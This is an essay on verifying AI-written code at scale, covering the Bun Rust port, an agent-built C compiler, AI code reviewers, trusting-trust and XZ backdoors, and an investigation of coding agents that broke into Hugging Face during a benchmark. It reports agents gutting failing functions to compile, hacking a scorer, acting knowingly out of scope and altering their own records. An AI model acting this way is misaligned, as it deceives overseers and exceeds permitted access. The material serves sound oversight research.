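If an engineer can read 400 lines an hour closely enough to find faults, reading 535,496 lines would take about 1,340 hours, or more than 33 weeks of full-time work. The reading rate is an assumption, and halving it would double these estimates. The merged change for the Rust version added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours to read, while 11 days contain only 264 hours. When the agents were writing fastest, at about 1,300 lines a minute, 195 people would have had to read without a break to keep up.

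The port also shows how the generator–verifier gap changes when people check code by reading it. Three engineers would spend about 6,000 hours writing the port by hand over a year, about 2.4 times as long as reading it once would take. Sumner estimates that the computing for the agents cost around $165,000. If a reader's time costs $100 an hour, reading the new code would cost about $252,000. Leaving out Sumner's own time, the gap is then about 0.65, so reading the code costs more than producing it.

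### What took the place of reading

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which are TypeScript programs that check Bun's behavior from the outside. The same tests therefore work whichever language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system, the suite made 1,386,826 checks in 60,624 tests. The work of writing it, *F* in the earlier formula for front-loading, was already done.

The agents also used compiler errors and failing tests as their work list. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the agents finished a first translation in about two days, but none of it worked. They then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and turned to the failing tests. Two days after the first run on Bun's shared test servers, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the change only after the full suite passed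 on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were really running. This was a sensible precaution because the agents, when told earlier to make the code compile, had replaced the functions that had errors with empty ones.

The old program served as an oracle, a reference for correct behavior. The translation followed the Zig code closely, file by file, so reviewers could compare each Rust file with its original. AI reviewers did most of this comparison. Sumner read the porting guide that all the agents followed, watched the outputs for problems, and read what he calls a lot of the code side by side with the original.

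By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that worked in the old Bun and broke in the new one. One came from a statement that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` and its contents out of the finished product. One such statement contained a step needed to reload a web page as a developer edits it, so that feature broke in the finished product but still worked in debugging builds. In another case, an agent gave a storage block room for 64 file names instead of 2,048. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed.

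All 19 got past more than a million checks. But running the old and new versions on a large enough project would have revealed the second fault at once, without anyone having to work out the right answer. An original program supplies the expected result for any input, but someone still has to choose inputs that reveal the differences.

A difference between the old and new versions of a program isn't always a fault. One of Bun's tests expected an error from a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version couldn't read anything so deep. The Rust version uses less memory for such files and read this one successfully, so it failed the test. Comparing the two versions can show that the behavior has changed, but a person has to decide whether the change matters.

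Evidence from use is encouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the port since a release in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch. He also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. But the 19 regressions are only the known ones, and the Rust compiler can't fully check the roughly 4 percent of the code in blocks marked as unsafe.

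### A compiler that borrowed its answers

Agents can also write large systems without translating existing ones. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in nearly 2,000 sessions, for about 20,000 dollars in computing. The compiler has 100,000 lines and can compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families. At the rates assumed above, reading the compiler's code once would take 250 hours and cost 25,000 dollars.

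Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent his time on the checks. According to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, he built test programs that print only a few summary lines, because long output made the agents lose track of their task. He also added a fast mode that runs 1 to 10 percent of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing without making progress.

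The approach stalled when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A failing test of one feature shows roughly where the fault is, but a kernel that doesn't work shows only that the compiler has mistranslated some part of it. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026) describes the solution. Carlini had the established compiler GCC translate most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler translate the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault was in the files GCC had translated. If it failed, he could split the suspect files and try again. With one faulty file among 10,000, halving the suspect files each time finds it in about 14 rounds.

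So even this project had a reference program. C also has a written standard and decades of accumulated test programs. Few new products start with so much. The compiler was still incomplete. *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project, mentions limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, including a missing component for 16-bit code.

Zhao and colleagues probably tested the same compiler for *SpecBench*, although they counted 186,000 lines. GCC rejects the invalid programs that this compiler wrongly accepted, so comparing the two on such programs would have exposed the fault. As with Bun, correct answers were available, but nobody had tested the relevant cases.

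Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and LLVM, a toolkit that many compilers use, reviewed the code itself. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code, and that rewriting and translating existing programs, where the original serves as a reference for the new version, is becoming a job for AI.

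### Software with no earlier version

Checking remains practical at this scale when a source of correct answers already exists independently of the agents. Much of what companies build has no such source. A new feature, for example, has no earlier version to compare with. At the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues estimate that pull requests adding features grew by a factor of 2.1 per developer, faster than pull requests overall.

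The team would have to write the answers down, which can take longer than reading the code. If each of Bun's 60,624 tests took 15 minutes to write, the suite would have taken about 15,000 hours, six times as long as reading the Rust code once. Developers often produce many tests from one template, so the true figure may be much lower, but the suite clearly did much to make the port possible.

Agents can write tests too, but they tend to base them on what the code already does. A team could instead write scenarios, which describe what a customer does and what should happen, and hide them from the agents. For the online shop, one scenario might be that a member buys a coat on sale, returns it, and gets back exactly what they paid. The team could then forbid human code review, accept whatever passes, and have its engineers work on scenarios instead of reading code. But these scenarios are held-out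 tests, so they miss whatever the team didn't think of, and Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between scores on visible and held-out tests widens as programs grow.

An inherited oracle also covers less of the software over time. The Zig version of Bun can be used to settle disputes about how Bun behaved in May 2026, but not to check features the team adds later. The tests for those features will be only as good as their writers' understanding.

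### Whether people must still read the code

Some engineers think people should stop reading most code and instead supervise what goes into the agents. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described steps of AI adoption in a thread that rentierdigital.xyz, a personal blog, dates to July 17, 2026. In the early steps, people keep AI away from important work or work one-on-one with an agent. By step 3, as Bodkin and colleagues describe it, people supervise mostly through automatic reviews and control over the agents' inputs, and step in only for exceptions. When something goes wrong, the engineer asks what information the agent lacked and supplies it for next time. At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, most of them started by other agents, and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny wrote that Anthropic was at step 3 and moving toward 4.

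The Bun port shows the appeal of this. When agents began adding long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours. Changing the instructions affected every file they wrote afterwards, whereas fixing a workaround by hand would have corrected only that workaround.

The opposing view is that checking real code against a specification is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues classify writing code for an experiment as a crisp task. But programming contests are crisp because someone has supplied an automatic checker, and experiments rarely come with one. A specification leaves out many requirements, and the trade-offs between speed, security and reliability often become clear only in the details of the code. Writing the code also raises questions that change the specification,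 and someone who reads only the specification will miss how the agent answered them.

Suppose an experiment compares five ways of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the agent's scoring code mistakenly counts an empty reply as a refusal. The program runs, its tests pass, and a method that mostly produces empty replies scores best. No one knows what the result should be, because the experiment was run to find out. Running more experiments won't necessarily expose the mistake, and researchers are less likely to look for one when a result pleases them than when it disappoints them.

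Defenders of Cherny's approach can answer that human readers miss things too. The regressions in Bun support both sides. A reader could easily have missed the vanishing statement, because the Zig and Rust lines look alike. But the agent had left a comment beside the figure of 64 calling it a placeholder until a later phase. Although the tests and the AI reviewers missed this, a person who read that line would probably have asked about it.

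Reading only part of a program can still be useful. In the training experiment, the code that decides what counts as a refusal might be 200 lines long, which takes half an hour to read at the assumed rate. An error there spoils every result, while an error elsewhere often causes a crash or a strange number. A supervisor who can't read a million lines can still read the tests, the scoring code and the parts that handle passwords or payments. Choosing what to read is harder when the dangerous part of a program isn't obvious in advance.

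Human review also requires people who can still understand the code they read. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that learning a new programming library with AI help made developers worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging. If that effect lasts, *V* for human review will rise while *G* keeps falling.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, which no company has tried yet. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible for it to explain its design and behavior without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they could. The auditors would check only a sample, so their work wouldn't grow with every line of code. If the staff failed to understand a quarter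 of the contributions, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they failed to understand 5 percent, the same chance would require 90 audits. The audits can detect a general loss of understanding, but they would probably miss a single badly understood component.

The audits would interrupt a practice that is already well advanced. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attribute at least 75 percent of their new code to AI. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who warns that his colleagues are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of AI-written code. He admits, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that there is no real choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read the first copy's code.

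## Using AI to check AI-written code

The main reply to the shortage of human reviewers is to have a second copy of a model read the first copy's code, and companies already do this at scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it was also checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. If AI can check code as well as write it, the cost of checking may fall along with the cost of producing, and the first premise of the special-case argument could still hold even though people can no longer read everything.

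### Pointing to a flaw

The method depends on Christiano's point that a correct claim about a flaw is usually easy to confirm. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. Its code checked whether a file's full address began with `/safedir`. A second model, CriticGPT, commented that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A person can confirm this by trying `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which begins with the right text but lies outside the folder. Without the comment, the person would have had to think of that case.

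The AI reviewer searches the code for flaws, which takes computing time, and people only confirm what it reports. Their work then grows with the number of comments instead of the number of lines. If AI reviewers had made one comment for every 500 lines of Bun's Rust port, and each comment had taken ten minutes to confirm, people would have needed about 340 hours, compared with 2,520 to read the code. A test that reproduces the flaw can reduce the time further.

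Trębacz and colleagues similarly explain the advantage by saying that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted checks. In their experiment, the reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computing the writer had used. But the known faults were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, so the experiment could not count faults that everyone had missed.

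False alarms use up the time that the method saves. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*p* × *S* − *K* − (1 − *p*) × *A*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is what catching the flaw saves, *K* is the cost of checking the comment, and *A* is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose *K* is ten minutes and *A* is five. A comment about a flaw that would cost three hours later is worth making if it has more than an 8 percent chance of being right. If the flaw would cost only 15 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75 percent. OpenAI therefore trained its reviewer to raise fewer and more serious points, accepting that it would miss some flaws. Letting the reviewer see the whole project and run code helped on both counts: it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

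A review that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 percent of changes contain a serious flaw, and the reviewer flags 70 percent of those changes and 10 percent of the sound ones. After a clean review, the chance of a serious flaw is still about 8 percent. The reviewer would have to flag about 96 percent of the flawed changes to bring that down to 1 percent.

### CriticGPT

To measure how often a critic misses bugs, researchers need programs whose bugs they already know. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. The contractors were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not enforce this strictly. The researchers trained CriticGPT,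 a version of GPT-4, to write critiques that contractors rated highly.

McAleese and colleagues then compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs. Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time. The researchers attribute the contractors' results mostly to short reviews and unfamiliarity with particular code libraries, and they expect some people could have beaten the models.

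For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63 percent of cases, but OpenAI's two accounts differ on who wrote the other critiques. The paper's abstract says people wrote them, while the company's announcement says ChatGPT did.

CriticGPT also invented problems, and its longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited or deleted comments in its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer invented problems. These results are two years old and concern short pieces of code, mostly with bugs that a critic could point to in one place. Trębacz and colleagues write that the approach was not suitable for practical use until they made changes that included adding access to the whole project.

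### Training a model to write checkable answers

A critic has to work with whatever answer it receives, but OpenAI researchers also tried training the model to write answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used grade-school math problems with known answers. They first rewarded a model only for getting the final answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions.

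The researchers then trained two models against each other in repeated rounds. The prover wrote solutions, and the verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's initial training compute, judged them. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover worked in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it.
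3. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that had fooled the verifier, joined the examples for the next round.

The sneaky role exposes the verifier to answers designed to fool it, which an ordinary set of mistakes would not contain. Over successive rounds, the prover needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions. The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although only a small model had judged them during training.

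The helpful prover achieved half of the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone had produced, and the researchers call this loss a legibility tax. They think it might shrink if one model solved the problem and a second made the solution readable. The experiment did not involve code, and it required a supply of problems with known answers.

It also gives a reason to be cautious about having a model review its own work. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though poorly chosen training settings may also explain the result.

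### AI reviewers in real projects

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviewers' comments on ordinary software by analyzing 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They counted a suggestion that included replacement code as adopted if the project's final code moved closer to that replacement.

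| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with replacement code | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Of these, suggestions about defects | 616 | 33,019 |
| Share of defect suggestions adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |

Multiplying these figures gives about 14,500 adopted human suggestions and 14,600 adopted AI ones. Developers also had to deal with about 73,000 AI suggestions that they did not adopt, or five for each one they did. For repairing defects, the projects adopted about 330 human suggestions and 5,500 AI ones. The human figure understates how many defects people found, because human reviewers often describe a fault or ask a question without writing the replacement code.

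Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*. They studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects, and found that people had marked as resolved 72.9 percent of the comments from GitHub's Copilot, 67.2 percent from Cursor and 54.8 percent from OpenAI's Codex. But developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so these rates probably overstate how many comments were useful. OpenAI's own figure is in between. Trębacz and colleagues report that 46 percent of its reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex led the author to change the code, compared with 53 percent on those written by people.

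Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the advice. In 112, the developer replied that the code was meant to work that way, and in 67 the comment was wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) similarly found in a direct test that language models frequently judged correct code to violate its requirements. Respondents to the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained of feedback that was wrong because the AI had not considered relevant code outside the pull request.

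Adoption is an imperfect measure of a reviewer's quality, since developers can reject good advice and accept bad advice. Code grew longer and more complex after projects adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) argues for the stricter test of whether the final program is more correct than the draft, counting the faults the review introduced as well as those it removed. None of these field studies can measure the share of flaws AI reviewers miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real project.

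AI review also changes what people do. About 85 to 87 percent of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended without a reply to its first comment. Human reviewers often ask why the author did something. These questions made up 31 percent of their opening comments on human-written code and 17 percent on AI-written code, while more than 95 percent of AI comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. A team that relies on AI reviewers may therefore fix more bugs while fewer of its members learn why the code works as it does. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

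### Reviewers that miss the same flaws

Adding a second AI reviewer makes a clean review more reliable only if the second catches flaws that the first misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 100 out of 1,000 flaws. If their misses are independent, about 10 flaws get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first missed, 50 do. If they miss exactly the same flaws, all 100 do, and the second review adds nothing.

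In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, programmers from two universities worked without communicating, and each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 27 programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to a later analysis, a small number of mistakes caused most of the joint failures, and many of those mistakes involved geometric calculations that the specification required.

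Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using the same specification and 23 AI models. The models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed a screen of 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

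Redundancy still reduced failures. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted on the answer failed on an average of 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups had no failures at all. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 percent of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

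These two experiments concern models that write code, and a reviewer might make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models as judges in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, though on multiple-choice questions instead of code. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. As a result, a model grading another model's answers accepted mistakes it would have made itself, and gave inflated scores to less accurate models, especially those from the same company. More accurate models also had more similar errors. Better models should miss fewer flaws, but adding a second good model as a reviewer may catch fewer additional flaws than its accuracy suggests.

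Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI had reviewed AI-written code, and in 94 percent of them the reviewer was the agent that wrote the code. Some of this overlap between writer and reviewer is easy to remove. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model tends to approve its own work when it reviews it in the same session, with its earlier reasoning still in view. Giving only the finished work to a fresh session of the same model produced better reviews than asking for a second review in the original session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared only 52.2 percent of their combined findings, so repeating a review can reveal something new. That figure doesn't measure how many flaws the model would miss every time.

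OpenAI's reviewer and the agent whose code it reviews also use the same underlying model. As Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to catch known faults declined faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could subtler faults in AI-written code. The researchers also watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but say they have no clean way to measure this directly.

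A less accurate second reviewer can be the better choice if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 percent of flaws. One candidate for second reviewer also misses 10 percent overall, and it misses 80 percent of the flaws the first one missed, so 8 percent of all flaws get past both. Another candidate misses 20 percent overall but only 30 percent of those the first one missed, so 3 percent get past both. A company that compared only individual scores would pick the worse candidate, so it has to test the reviewers together on programs with known flaws.

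### Code as a place to test oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI work that they cannot judge unaided. McAleese and colleagues presented CriticGPT as a test of such a method on a realistic task, after earlier work had relied mainly on multiple-choice questions about short stories. Code suits these tests because running a program can settle some disputes between reviewers.

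Being able to test a reviewer's claim is useful because the majority can be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. By contrast, if 14 reviewers approve the file-opening function and one points out that `/safedir-old` passes the check, a single run shows that the one is right.

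Being able to run code also lets researchers grade an oversight method. They can give people programs and an AI critic, and ask them to judge the code from argument alone, without running it. Running held-out tests afterward shows how often people were right, and whether the critic improved their verdicts or only made them more confident. If researchers plant a flaw in advance, as in the CriticGPT study, they also know what the reviewers should have found.

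Running a program can't settle every dispute about its code, however. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, one AI reviewer commented that an alert took too long to disappear, and the developer answered that this was the desired behavior. Running the program would show how long the alert stays up, but not how long it should. Developers replied this way more often than they said a comment was factually wrong, so even in software, an oversight method has to handle many claims that depend on what somebody wants.

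McAleese and colleagues also tested their critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which were not about programming. When the critic identified a problem, a person read its critique, and in 24 percent of these cases the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. The critic had probably found real faults, but its critiques could also have persuaded some people of faults that weren't there. With a program, the researchers could have run the code to check whether the faults were real.

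## When a program's behavior does not reveal its purpose

Running a program can show whether a reported fault is real, but not whether someone put it there on purpose. Suppose the online shop's discount function contains an extra line that sets the price to zero for customer number 4,417,902. A supervisor can ask whether the function does what its tests require, whether it does anything else, and why its author wrote it that way.

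Running the tests answers the first question. The function charges 40 dollars for the 50-dollar coat and passes. They only partly answer the second question, because each run shows what happens for one customer, and the tests probably don't include this one. Running the function gives no information about the author's reasons. One programmer might have added the line to try out the payment page without charging a card, and then forgotten to remove it. Another might have added it to get free coats. Both would have written identical code, so no test, proof or careful reading could tell the two functions apart. An investigator would need other evidence, such as whether the programmer ever ordered anything or mentioned the line to colleagues.

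The first premise of the special-case argument, that checking code takes little effort and is nearly conclusive, is much more plausible when the question is whether a program passes tests than when it is what else the program does, or why.

### A branch for a single number

Suppose the extra line takes effect only when a 64-bit input has one particular value. The input has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion runs a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A thousand machines could do it in about seven months, but only for one function with one such input. A tester who tries a million values at random has about one chance in 18 trillion of finding the one that triggers the line.

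The rule of three doesn't help. After three billion clean runs on random inputs, the tester could claim with 95 percent confidence that the function misbehaves on fewer than one input in a billion. The claim would be true, but anyone who knew the triggering value could make the function misbehave on the first attempt.

Checks that use the program's text do better. A coverage tool would list the extra line among those that no test had run, and a person who read the line would see the odd condition. An attempt to prove that the function always follows the discount formula would fail. But a large program has many lines that tests never run, and perhaps nobody will read them all. By Rice's theorem, no tool can reliably find such conditions in every program. A proof that the price is correct wouldn't show whether the function also sends the customer's address somewhere.

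A supervisor's confidence that code is free of this kind of fault depends almost entirely on what they know about its author. Suppose the supervisor thinks a hidden condition like this appears in one in a million functions written by a trusted colleague, and in one in ten written by a stranger with a motive for theft. A million clean runs would barely change either estimate, because the runs would almost certainly have been clean whether or not the function contained the condition.

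### Clean source code and a corrupted compiler

Reading the code may not be enough either. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave the classic argument in the lecture he delivered on receiving the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts from the fact that programmers write the compiler for the language C in C itself, so an existing version of the compiler has to translate the source code of the next one. He then describes an attack in three steps:

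1. He changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a second password that he knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this.
2. He adds another change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it puts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this version once, installs it as the official compiler, and deletes both changes from the source code.

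Afterwards the source code of both the compiler and the login program is clean, but every new copy of either one contains his additions. Thompson concluded that examining source code can't protect people from untrusted code, and in the lecture's subtitle he suggested that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software."

In his doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler developed a good technical response to this problem, a test called diverse double-compiling. Let *s* be the compiler's source code and *A* the suspect compiler, which produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles *s*. The tester compiles *s* with an unrelated compiler, *T*, to get a new compiler, *X*, and then compiles *s* again with *X* to get *Y*.

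*X* and *A* probably won't be bit-for-bit identical, because *T* translates code in its own way. But if both are faithful translations of *s*, they must produce the same output from the same input, so *Y* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's additions and *T* does not, *Y* will be clean and will differ from *A*. *T* can have other faults, as long as it translates *s* correctly and doesn't contain the same attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways.

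Reproducible builds let people check ordinary software by comparing separately compiled copies. Developers remove details that vary between compilations, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same program. If one company's servers add something, its copy will differ from everyone else's. The copies will still match if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, so the compiler needs a separate test.

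These methods address Thompson's point about the gap between the source code and the program that runs. They don't help with a malicious line in the source code itself. Someone still has to find that line, understand it, and decide whether it is a mistake.

### How an engineer noticed the XZ Utils backdoor

A case from 2024 involved all three questions. Two releases of XZ Utils, a widely used set of file-compression tools, contained a backdoor, or concealed way into a computer. The compromised code got through the project's own release process and into the development version of Debian, a major Linux distribution.

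Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor because of its side effects. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), describes odd symptoms he had seen on Debian machines over several weeks. Logins through ssh, the standard program for connecting to a remote computer, were using a lot of processor time, and valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, was reporting some. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then traced the problem to the XZ project itself. The symptoms showed that the software was doing something besides its job, and a backdoor without them might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

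The symptoms did not show who was responsible. Freund thought it more likely that the developer who had submitted the code was involved than that somebody had taken over the developer's computer, because the activity had gone on for weeks and the developer had discussed related "fixes" on several mailing lists. Delalande (2024) quoted this judgment in a reply to Freund and hoped that a recent set of Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. An honest mistake in a compression tool would have given much less reason to look again at the kernel.

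### Output checking and process checking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes the two kinds of evidence Freund used. Output checking, which Carlsmith calls output-focused verification, judges the thing produced, while process checking, or process-focused verification, judges how it was produced and by what kind of agent. He uses "verification" for any route to justified confidence. Someone who wants to know whether a solar cell works can measure the electricity it generates, which is output checking. They can also reason that the manufacturer has a good record and would face lawsuits if it lied, which is process checking.

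Relying on someone else's judgment can count as either. Carlsmith treats an independent auditor's test report on the solar cell as output checking. If the manufacturer pays and staffs the auditor, the report is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer, so it adds little. The same concern applies when an AI model reviews code written by another copy of itself.

Pure output checking is rare. Carlsmith's example is factoring, where multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are right, no matter who supplied them. Most other tests rely on some assumption about the maker. The usual tests of a solar cell are good at detecting the faults that ordinary companies produce, but an extremely capable adversary might design a cell that passes them and still doesn't work. Carlsmith thinks a good part of the problem of aligning AI is that, as AI systems become better at deceiving people or work faster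 than people can follow, checking the output themselves gives people less reason for confidence. They then have to rely more on process checking or on independent evaluators.

Process checking of coding agents is already common. Thaman's command logs, which exposed o3's copied answers, are an example.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. The agents were taking a cybersecurity benchmark, and they could have broken in to steal its answers, to learn how its scorer worked, or to collect passwords and computing power. The break-in itself is consistent with all three purposes.

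Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used process evidence to investigate the motive. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board they weren't supposed to have. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

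The benchmark, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By the benchmark's own estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce a correct flag without doing the task. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating.

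They were probably wrong about that. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so a correct flag would have been enough to pass, even though the instructions restricted how it could be obtained.

The agents' belief helps explain their conduct. They already had the answers, so they had little need for an answer key, but they badly needed to know how the scorer would judge them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that understanding the scorer seems to have been the main motive. They also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, allowing for more than one reason per agent.

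| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A task solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to assign each agent one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 percent. So reports that the agents were seeking the benchmark's solutions were partly right. The investigators add that the two motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer had treated them.

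The reasoning records also showed that many agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task, which the break-in alone could not show. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue. A supervisor would want to know whether agents had misunderstood the limits or understood and ignored them, because clearer instructions would help only in the first case.

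This evidence has serious weaknesses. The investigators did not have time to inspect the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made them, also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that agents had altered parts of their own records in about 7 percent of transcripts, though all the alterations they found were small and obvious tests.

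Evidence beyond the classifications also supports the finding about the scorer. The messages show agents spending days on ways to make cheating look legitimate after they already had the flags, which would have been pointless if they had thought the flags were enough. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation also lists learning about the scorer as the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning.

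The investigation was not meant to explain why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do this. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to examine after such incidents whether specific training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### How far to rely on written reasoning

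Modern AI models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. These steps are the closest thing investigators have to an agent's own account of its reasons. The account may be incomplete or false, but researchers can test how informative it is. They give a model tasks, then have a second model read the steps and answer a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. They then compare the second model's answers with known facts.

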